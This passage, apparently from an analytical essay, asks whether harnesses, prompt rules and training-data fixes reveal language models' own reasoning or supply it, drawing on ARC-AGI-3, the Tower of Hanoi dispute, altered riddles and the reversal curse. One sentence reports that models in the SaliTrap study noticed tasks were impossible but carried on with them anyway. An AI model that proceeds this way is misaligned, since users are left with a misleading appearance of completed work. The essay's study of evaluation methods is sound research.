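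DeepSeek V4 Pro had a selectivity of 0.88 on these pairs, the highest of the ten models and slightly above the human figure, but it avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap. The tests involve different tasks, and SaliTrap kept the items that models got wrong, so neither number measures the model's general ability. Neither study includes Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists among the company's most recent models.

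### Prompt rules in deployed products

Companies use prompt rules to repair their own chatbots. Willison (2025), writing in May, quoted two from Claude's system prompt. One told Claude to number each letter, word or character before answering a counting question. The other told it to quote every condition of a familiar puzzle word for word, to check whether the puzzle was a new variant. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* calls rules like these hotfixes, written to foil well-known trick questions such as how many Rs there are in "raspberry".

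Neither rule gives away an answer. The counting rule supplies a procedure that works for any word. A model receives a word as one or a few tokens, so the letters aren't separate in its input, and the rule gets around this by having the model write out each letter with a number. The puzzle rule addresses pattern reproduction more directly. A model that has seen a famous riddle many times may give the famous answer even when someone has changed the riddle, and copying out the conditions puts the change into the text just before the answer. This works in much the same way as Jo's task line.

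Later prompts dropped both rules. The full prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, published on Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, contain no rule about counting or puzzles. The tone and formatting instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 don't have one either (Anthropic, *System Prompts*, 2026). These prompts apply to Claude's website and apps but not to the API, the service through which software calls the model. Jo used the API, so the car wash results come from Claude without any of Anthropic's own prompt rules.

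In *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, Breunig (2025) writes that Anthropic almost certainly replaced the older rules with reinforcement learning when it trained Claude 4. That is plausible, but Anthropic's prompts don't include a reason for the change. The company may also have decided that the rules weren't worth the space. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar said in July 2026 that the company's newest models work better with a shorter prompt and that examples tend to constrain them.

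If newer models count letters correctly without the rule, people who think rules trigger an existing ability can say the model now uses it unprompted, while sceptics can say training has covered the famous questions. Testing the model with the old rule restored, on unusual words or newly altered riddles, would help to decide between them. If the rule still improves the answers, the model still partly depends on it.

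## Whether a harness shows the model's reasoning or its designer's

Removing a rule from a prompt shows how much a model depends on it. Removing a harness can show the same thing, but the results are harder to interpret because a harness can do part of the work itself. If a model can solve a problem only with a harness, some of the reasoning may have come from the harness's designer.

### Games without instructions

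The main test case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to succeed the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to find out by experimenting, without instructions, what the keys do and how to win. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, including a "semi-private" set of 55 used to test companies' models.

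In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation scores a model on each level it completes as

(h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number for people who completed the level on their first attempt. Suppose people need 10 actions. A model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In practice, official runs stop a model once it has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21.

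At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. A model would get about 0.5% if it matched people on the opening level of one game in ten and completed nothing else. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, but the average person does much worse than 100%.

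These scores came from runs with almost no harness. Before the launch, the foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without it.

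The foundation concludes that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its example only partly supports this. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked on, but the harness still carried over to it, or at least to a variant of it. It didn't carry over to BP35. The result shows more clearly that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls, so an inability to do either doesn't explain its low score.

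The foundation's wider worry is overfitting, which means preparing a system so closely for a test that its score is weak evidence of ability at anything else. Task-specific overfitting is preparing for the very games in the test. To show how easy this is, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. The harness is a small version of Block's machine, and nobody would say that it reasons. Domain-specific overfitting is preparing for games of this kind, for example by training on thousands of imitations or by building useful strategies into the harness. Such a system might do well on new ARC-AGI-3 games without improving at anything else.

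To avoid rewarding either, the foundation decided that its official leaderboard would show models without special harnesses. It put other people's harness results on a separate community leaderboard, which it didn't verify.

### Whether memory counts as help

The official test still needed software to pass the grids to the model and return its moves. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that this software deleted the model's private chain of thought after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again for each move.

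OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the earlier reasoning, and instead of deleting old material it used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the foundation's human testers averaged 48% on the same games.

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The other harness uses OpenAI's own settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

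| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The usually quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is large at every level. Astra generally did better with more effort under the standard harness, while effort made almost no difference with OpenAI's settings. We would expect this if much of the extra thinking went into recovering what the model had already worked out. But OpenAI's settings raised the score by more than 60 points even with no reasoning effort, when there was presumably little private thinking to save, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

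I think OpenAI's settings remove a handicap rather than give the model outside help. Firestone's standard for a fair test is to remove the obstacle without supplying part of the solution. The settings contain no facts about the games and no advice on how to play them, and they preserve only the model's own text and what it has already seen. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. The people who set the human standard could remember the previous move, so a model that can do the same is in a fairer position.

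The foundation has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness anyway. It treats all companies' models alike, and it tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. Astra did this fairly well. It invented a compact shorthand for its notes, with entries for steps such as extending one moving part to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2. But deciding what to write down is a separate skill from working out the rules of a game, and a model could score low with the standard harness because it lacks either one. ARC Prize now publishes both results because it considers them answers to different questions.

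Sol still scored just 38.3% with both settings changed, so memory wasn't its only difficulty. Astra scored higher with the standard harness, on games the foundation describes as harder.

### Whether Astra had seen the games

Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Schema* (2026) lists Astra's training data as running to April 2026. The public games came out in March, so Astra may have trained on them and on what people wrote about them. But the scores above are for the semi-private games, which the foundation hadn't published and had designed to differ from the public ones. Some could have leaked when the foundation tested earlier models over the internet, but it considers this risk small. Astra is therefore unlikely to have memorised their solutions.

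Domain-specific overfitting is harder to rule out. A company could have generated many similar games and trained its model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt never mentioned the code.

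In the table of dates, no model whose training data ends before March 2026 scores above 7.8% on the semi-private games with the standard harness. The two models that score higher are Claude Opus 5, with 30.2%, and Astra. They are also among the newest models in the table and may be more capable, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether exposure to the games helped.

Exposure can't explain the difference between Astra's two scores, though, because the same weights produced both.

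### Harnesses that supply a method

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, preserves notes and also requires the model to write its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness runs this program on every past move and reports any wrong predictions. Once the program fits the past moves, the model can pick a target and have the harness use the program to search for a series of actions that reaches it. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a result differs from the program's prediction.

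In one level, the program correctly predicted 138 of the 139 recorded moves. Its one error was predicting that a key would stay orange when it turned blue. The model added a rule for the colour change, and the new version predicted all 139 moves correctly. A standard search method then tried 2,496 moves inside the program and found a 15-step plan.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general harness for programming, and 99.2% in Schema. Zeng and colleagues also took parts of Schema away and tested what was left on the ten longest games, using the weaker Claude Opus 4.8:

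| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Theory written in prose, not as a program | 58.8% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Every part of Schema helped. People designed the method these parts make up, but none of the parts contains a rule of any game, so the model had to discover the rules. A theory that fitted what had already happened was useful only if it also led to good moves. Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know. A sceptic would say that forming and testing theories is a large part of reasoning, and that Schema's designers supplied that part.

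Schema's designers could study the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so the 99.2% score, taken alone, might reflect overfitting. But they also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium effort, Astra won 11 of DiG-bench's 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema, so the method evidently isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3. It may still be specific to worlds that follow exact rules, since a program can't predict a customer or a patient nearly as well.

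A much smaller change can also help. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, told a model to stop and report whenever it was unsure, instead of continuing until it finished. Nobody read the reports, and a short script replied with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to carry on. Average scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its effort setting.

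Rodionov then had the script restart a level whenever the model lost. The model already had the information that it could restart and when it should, but moving this decision into the script still closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the general harness and one designed for ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can have information without using it reliably, as also happened with the models that detected SaliTrap's impossible tasks but went ahead with them anyway. Part of the improvement may come from extra thinking, however, because the better-scoring versions used more computation and Rodionov didn't separate its effect from that of the script.

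Models can also design harnesses themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a model studies its own failures and rewrites its instructions, tools and memory. The study used 45 computing tasks to improve the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. Three models averaged 63.2% on the test tasks with both the original harness and the rewritten one. Without an automatic check on the answers, letting a model try each task five times and pick its best attempt worked better than rewriting the harness.

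On ARC-AGI-3, models were allowed to revise their harness separately for each game while they played. Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3% to 77.5%, and the score of GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller relative of Sol, rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. The models wrote tools for tasks such as comparing one frame with the next. On TR87, the game from the Duke experiment, Terra's score rose from 11.8% to 100%.

The model made these tools, so it would be odd to call them outside help, and a model that uses them is still solving the task itself. But the results on computing tasks suggest that many of the models' improvements were of little use beyond the task they were made for.

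### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers had argued about the same issue a year earlier over a much older puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

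In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzle to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models did well with a few disks, began to fail at seven or eight, and soon got almost nothing right. Near the point of failure, their reasoning also got shorter, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt made no real difference, even though following a method should be easier than discovering one.

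*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the tests. It was clearly right about another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a boat. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the original study had counted models as wrong for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases, but pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

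Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space or chose to stop. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before that, so if he is right, they must have chosen to stop early. Some did write that they were stopping to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came at around move 40, and stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move.

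When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could follow it. The program is so well known that they had probably seen it many times in training.

Accumulated mistakes are a simpler explanation for some of the failures. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets n moves in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it would solve ten disks 36% of the time and twenty disks practically never. Even with one mistake in a million moves, it would fail at twenty disks about two times in three, as would a person who understood the puzzle perfectly but made mistakes at the same rate.

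This doesn't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found. An error rate high enough to cause a mistake by around move 40 would also spoil about half of all 31-move solutions, yet Claude almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. The models' accuracy per move seems to have fallen as the puzzle grew, which wouldn't happen if they were following a reliable procedure.

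### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks using GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Their harness, MAKER, limited each call to one move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the position that would result, which the harness passed to the next call.

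It also asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every other. To see why this works, suppose that the model is right with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the odds in favour of the right one are

(p / (1 − p))^k to 1

Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins, and the formula gives how many times likelier the first is. At 99.9% accuracy, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 999:

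| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If the model got one position wrong every time, more votes wouldn't help. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these tended to come with faulty reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

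Voting can't supply an ability that the model lacks. If the model gave the right move only 40% of the time and the same wrong one otherwise, and voting continued until one move led by three, the right move would win only 23% of the time. The harness makes a model more reliable at what it already usually gets right, which is close to what people who believe in elicitation say about fixes in general.

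But the designers gave the model a strategy, although one that models often suggest themselves, and decided how to divide the puzzle and what information each call needed. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish insight (finding a strategy) from execution (carrying it out), and present their result as being about execution. *The Illusion of Thinking* had also supplied an algorithm, so the algorithm can't explain the difference in results. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the result as a case of error correction, the principle that lets engineers build dependable computers and phone networks from parts that sometimes fail.

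### What written steps make possible

Passing the position from one call to the next prevents mistakes and also spares the model from having to work out the position from the whole list of moves at once. Someone who hears a long list of instructions for rearranging five different cups in a row can easily keep track by writing down the new order after each instruction. A language model that has to answer immediately must process the whole list in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

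Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what idealised transformers can compute if they write intermediate steps. The answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Steps written before answering | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a shallow circuit can solve, with many parts working at once |
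| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five cups |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n |

This is because each written step gives the model another run through its layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and discusses rearrangements of five objects. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that, with no limit on the steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program by writing down the program's state as it runs.

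These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They assume a slightly idealised transformer, and the claim that a model can't track the cups without writing out intermediate steps rests on a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved when the papers appeared. The results also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a real model could still follow a short list of rearrangements without writing out the steps.

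Still, they show that the same weights can take part in quite different computations, depending on whether the software keeps or deletes the model's written steps. Keeping the steps between moves in a game lets the model continue one long computation instead of starting again after each move. The theory doesn't prove that this is why Sol and Astra improved.

A harness can therefore change the mechanism of the whole system without changing the model's. MAKER reaches the solution through a million separate calls and their votes. "Patch" is an accurate description of what MAKER does for GPT-4.1-mini, which is no better at the puzzle on its own than before, but the system as a whole gets its answer in a different way.

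### Which of the two is the reasoner

Shojaee and colleagues think a test of reasoning should count only what the model does itself. Giving models access to tools makes them more helpful, they write, but "does not improve their reasoning". They compare this to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands. They also mention the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's story about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook.

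The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. OpenAI makes a similar argument about tests: they rarely measure a model by itself, and they should use the settings that customers use. This is clearly right for someone deciding whether to rely on a product, because the customer will never use the model without its harness.

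The exam comparison works better for some harnesses than for others. Software that solves integrals does the work that the exam is testing, but a sheet of paper only holds what the student writes. Nobody thinks that the paper did the calculus. It therefore helps to ask who supplied each part of the solution:

| Harness | Supplied by its designers | Supplied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of human moves | Every move | Nothing |
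| OpenAI's settings | Storage and a way to shorten the record | The rules it discovered, the plans and the moves |
| Schema | A method for testing theories, and search programs | The rules of each game and the choice of targets |
| MAKER | The strategy, the division into single moves and the voting | Each move and the resulting position |

With OpenAI's settings, the reasoning in the games is the model's by any ordinary standard. With Schema, the reasoning comes partly from the model and partly from the harness. Ordinary software searches through thousands of moves, but the search would be useless without the correct theory of the game that the model wrote. With MAKER, the model does little more than apply a rule correctly, and most of what looks impressive about a million perfect moves is the designers' work.

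The same distinction helps to predict whether a harness will work on new problems. The argument that fixes are patches implies that a harness will stop helping when the problem changes. OpenAI's settings still helped on 55 games that their designers hadn't seen, as we would expect if the model was doing the reasoning. Harnesses that models had improved on one set of computing tasks didn't help on another set. MAKER would need a new strategy and a new way of dividing the work into steps before it could start on a different puzzle, although Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with a version that divides up multiplication problems by itself.

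The line between model and harness also moves, because AI companies train models to do what harnesses used to do. This resembles Searle's reply to his critics that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that chain of thought began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. If a future model tests its theories as Schema does, but without a harness, that testing can no longer be credited to Schema's designers. People can still ask whether the model learned a general method or only learned to imitate one.

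## Whether training-data fixes reach beyond the cases they cover

A model that trains on examples of a method may learn the method, or only how to handle problems like the examples. Psychologists call improvement on new problems of the same kind near transfer. Far transfer is improvement on problems that look quite different but need the same skill. Suppose a developer trains a model on car wash questions. If the model then recommends driving to the tyre shop, that is near transfer. If it also points out that a recipe needs an oven the cook doesn't have, that is far transfer, because both tasks require spotting a condition nobody mentioned.

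The boundary between near and far transfer isn't sharp, but the distinction makes the dispute easier to test. Sceptics expect near transfer at most, as in DataAlchemy, while people who think a fix lets a model use an ability it already has expect some far transfer too.

### Three meanings of cleaning

People who say that they have "cleaned the data" may mean any of three things:

- They removed test questions from a model's training data, so that the model can't memorise the answers.
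- They corrected wrong answers or unclear questions in a test.
- They added training examples of a problem that the model got wrong.

Correcting a test doesn't change the model, so any change in its score comes from the measurement. Removing test questions from the training data or adding examples to it can change the model, but only if someone then trains it on the new data. Removing questions usually lowers the score and makes it a better guide to how the model does on new problems. Adding examples usually raises the score, at least on problems like the ones added.

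A test can need more than one kind of correction. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix faults in real software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Correcting the checks wouldn't undo the models' earlier training on those problems.

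### Riddles with the trick removed

A memorised answer can also cause errors when the question changes. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

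They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people, who each answered six questions:

| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on riddles altered to remove the trick, with Gemini 3.1 Pro declining the least. In about 91% of their wrong answers to the altered versions, the models assumed a trick that wasn't there. People tended to make the opposite mistake, taking the words literally in 58% of their wrong answers to the original riddles.

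People read the same question, "How is this possible?", and mostly took the altered riddles at face value, which weakens the defence that the wording invites a clever answer. The marking also accepted a clever answer to some of the altered riddles if the answer worked.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve its altered twin. Where a model would otherwise have had an even chance, recall that was one standard deviation better corresponded to a chance of about 59% on the riddle and 43% on the twin.

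This correlation is good evidence that the models were retrieving answers, but nobody removed the riddles from the training data and retrained the models to test it. Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got most of the twins right. The comparison with people is a little unfair, because hardly any of them knew the riddles, so most had no memorised answers to mislead them.

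The more important limit is that none of the models had thinking turned on. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left almost no room to go through the conditions first. Claude's prompt used to include a rule for this situation, which was to quote every condition of a familiar puzzle. Thinking might close much of the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

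The researchers also did not try a training fix. They ask whether training on such riddles would help and whether the benefit would extend beyond riddles. A developer who tried it would have to include both the original and the altered version of each riddle. Training only on the altered ones could teach a model to take everything literally, and it would then get the original riddles wrong instead.

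### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

An older test of the same kind uses school mathematics problems, and in this one the models do write out their steps. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from Apple, took 100 problems from the well-known GSM8K set and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the variants. In a harder test, the paper added a clause meant to have no effect on the answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The paper concluded that the models were matching patterns and not reasoning.

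Both results now look weaker, mostly because of problems with the tests. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the changed-number test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. There were just 100 original problems, so a single problem moves a model's score on them by a percentage point, and a drop of a few points can easily be luck. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for half of the eight significant changes.

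For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer statistically significant with any of the four other prompts Długosz and colleagues tried. Two of those prompts had the model write a program, so a computer did the arithmetic. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, but the original test couldn't distinguish a model that picks the right steps and then makes a mistake in a larger calculation from one that fails when the names change.

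*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the irrelevant-clause test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions, so Claude wrote new clauses and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 passed. One that passed mentions days off that a worker took in February, but the question is about a later period. A clause saying the goods were on sale for €12 last month failed because it leaves the reader with two possible prices.

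Accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024 when the test included all the clauses, but by no more than 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change, when it included only the 117 that passed. The test used the same version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple published its results, so the model's better performance came entirely from cleaning the test.

GPT-5.5 may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore, so the models could still have trouble with subtler ones. The post also goes too far in defending models that act on unclear clauses, such as a model that leaves out 4 of 20 apricots because the question calls them unusually small. Most people would count those 4, since they are still apricots.

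This history therefore provides little evidence about whether training fixes teach rules. GPT-4o ignored a clearly irrelevant clause without a fix, and for many of the other models it is uncertain whether changing the numbers caused any failure.

### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure that is much harder to blame on the test. A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can fail to say who directed that film. They used the name "reversal curse" for this failure, in which a model that learns "A is B" doesn't thereby learn "B is A". Barrington and the film are invented, so the model could learn the answer only from its training on that sentence.

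Some true sentences become false when reversed. For example, every dog is a mammal, but not every mammal is a dog. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a relation with a proper inverse, since a model that swapped A and B in every sentence would also be wrong.

The failure comes from how models learn. Predicting the next token in the sentence about Barrington trains the model to get from her name to the film, but not from the film to her name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. After training on facts in one direction only, the model gives the correct reverse answer exactly the same score as every wrong answer.

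The obvious fix, adding reversed sentences to the training data, can work for the facts that are reversed, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) show in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that it does little for others. They trained a model from scratch on 20,000 invented facts. The training data included both directions for 19,800 of these and only the forward direction for the other 200. The model got almost none of those 200 right in reverse, so it had evidently learned the reversed facts individually rather than a general rule for reversing facts of this kind.

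Masking works better. It hides part of a sentence and trains the model to fill the gap. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried masking on models that read a sentence in both directions at once and on ordinary language models. These are their results for facts whose reversed form was never in the training data:

| Facts | Ordinary training | Masking, two-way model | Masking, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
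| Invented symbols | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Masking is a less general solution than it appears. When the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets. To answer the question about the film, the model must have practised producing "Daphne Barrington" from the rest of her sentence, which is very close to practising the answer. The researchers also found signs that the models stored the two directions as separate entries, although their methods could have missed a more complicated link between them.

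Masking is still much more useful than writing reversed sentences by hand, because a program can apply it to every sentence in the training data. Its reach comes from covering so many cases. That may be enough for a developer, but the model still won't be able to recall a fact in reverse if it learned that fact without masking.

Language models use facts in the prompt much more flexibly than facts in their weights. When they fail at reversal, they seem to have trouble retrieving what they have learned, so the failure doesn't show that they don't understand reversal.

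### Facts that a model can recite but not use

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they fine-tuned six models on facts from medicine and academic publishing. For example, a model learned that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked the model which drug targets the genes that embryos express.

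The models could recite 97 to 100% of the separate facts, but they correctly answered only 5 to 18% of the questions that required linking two of them. They scored 77 to 98% on questions that asked what two facts had in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. Those higher scores are less impressive than they sound, because the model had already practised giving the same answer to each of the separate questions.

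Dai and colleagues suggest that learning stops too early. Once a model can recite a fact, its error on that fact is close to zero, so further training hardly changes the weights. But the model may have stored the fact in layers where the computation that links facts can't use it. To test this, they copied the model's internal activity for the key word from one layer into another. Accuracy on questions that require linking facts rose to between 18% and 54%, though this added no information.

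They chose where to copy from and to by checking which places gave the right answers, so these figures are an upper limit that a user could not reach. Even so, the result fits the elicitation view quite well. The models had the facts and some ability to combine them, but the fine-tuning had failed to make them apply that ability to those facts. A developer who tested the fix by asking for the facts one at a time would have called it a near-perfect success, yet it barely helped with questions one step away.

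### Removing one shortcut at a time

Training fixes can also make some answers worse. A shortcut is a feature that often appears with the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to that answer, such as a watermark found mostly on pictures of cats. Developers can remove a shortcut by adding edited examples in which it no longer predicts the answer. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) works out what happens when developers remove some shortcuts and miss others.

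In Alavi's simplified model, a classifier adds up the evidence for the right answer. The genuine feature always counts in favour, and each shortcut counts for or against, depending on the picture. The classifier is right if the total is above zero. Suppose that the animal's shape is worth 3, the background 4 and the watermark 2:

| Shortcut removed | Only the background misleads | Both shortcuts mislead |
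|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 (right) | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 (wrong) |
| Watermark | 3 − 4 = −1 (wrong) | 3 − 4 = −1 (wrong) |
| Background | 3 + 2 = 5 (right) | 3 − 2 = 1 (right) |

Removing the watermark makes the classifier get some pictures wrong that it used to get right, because the watermark had helped outweigh the background. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi proves that removing more shortcuts never makes the worst case worse, although it can worsen results for particular groups of pictures. Developers also don't need to remove every shortcut, because once the background is gone, the shape outweighs the watermark.

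Errors in the added examples can sharply reduce accuracy. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and otherwise perfect data, one edit that changed the animal but kept the old label reduced accuracy on the hardest group to zero. Real training data is rarely so uniform, and standard precautions against fitting every example exactly make the effect much smaller.

Alavi tested the theory on image classifiers, not language models, and a model that writes out its steps doesn't have to decide by adding up cues. But the seven models that Li and colleagues tested on the car wash problem did seem to add up cues when they had to answer immediately. Anyone who trains a model to stop relying on one misleading cue should therefore retest the questions it used to get right.

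### Random rewards

All of these fixes give a model some information about the right answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that RL can raise scores without any. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
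|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Responses picked by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model that improved when trained on them must already have had whatever produced the gain. Training with wrong or random rewards mostly had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

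Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of working through problems by writing Python code, which it can't run. Before training it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random or wrong rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers. They think the cause is clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far one update can change the model. Clipping slightly favours whatever the model already tends to do, so even random rewards can strengthen a habit.

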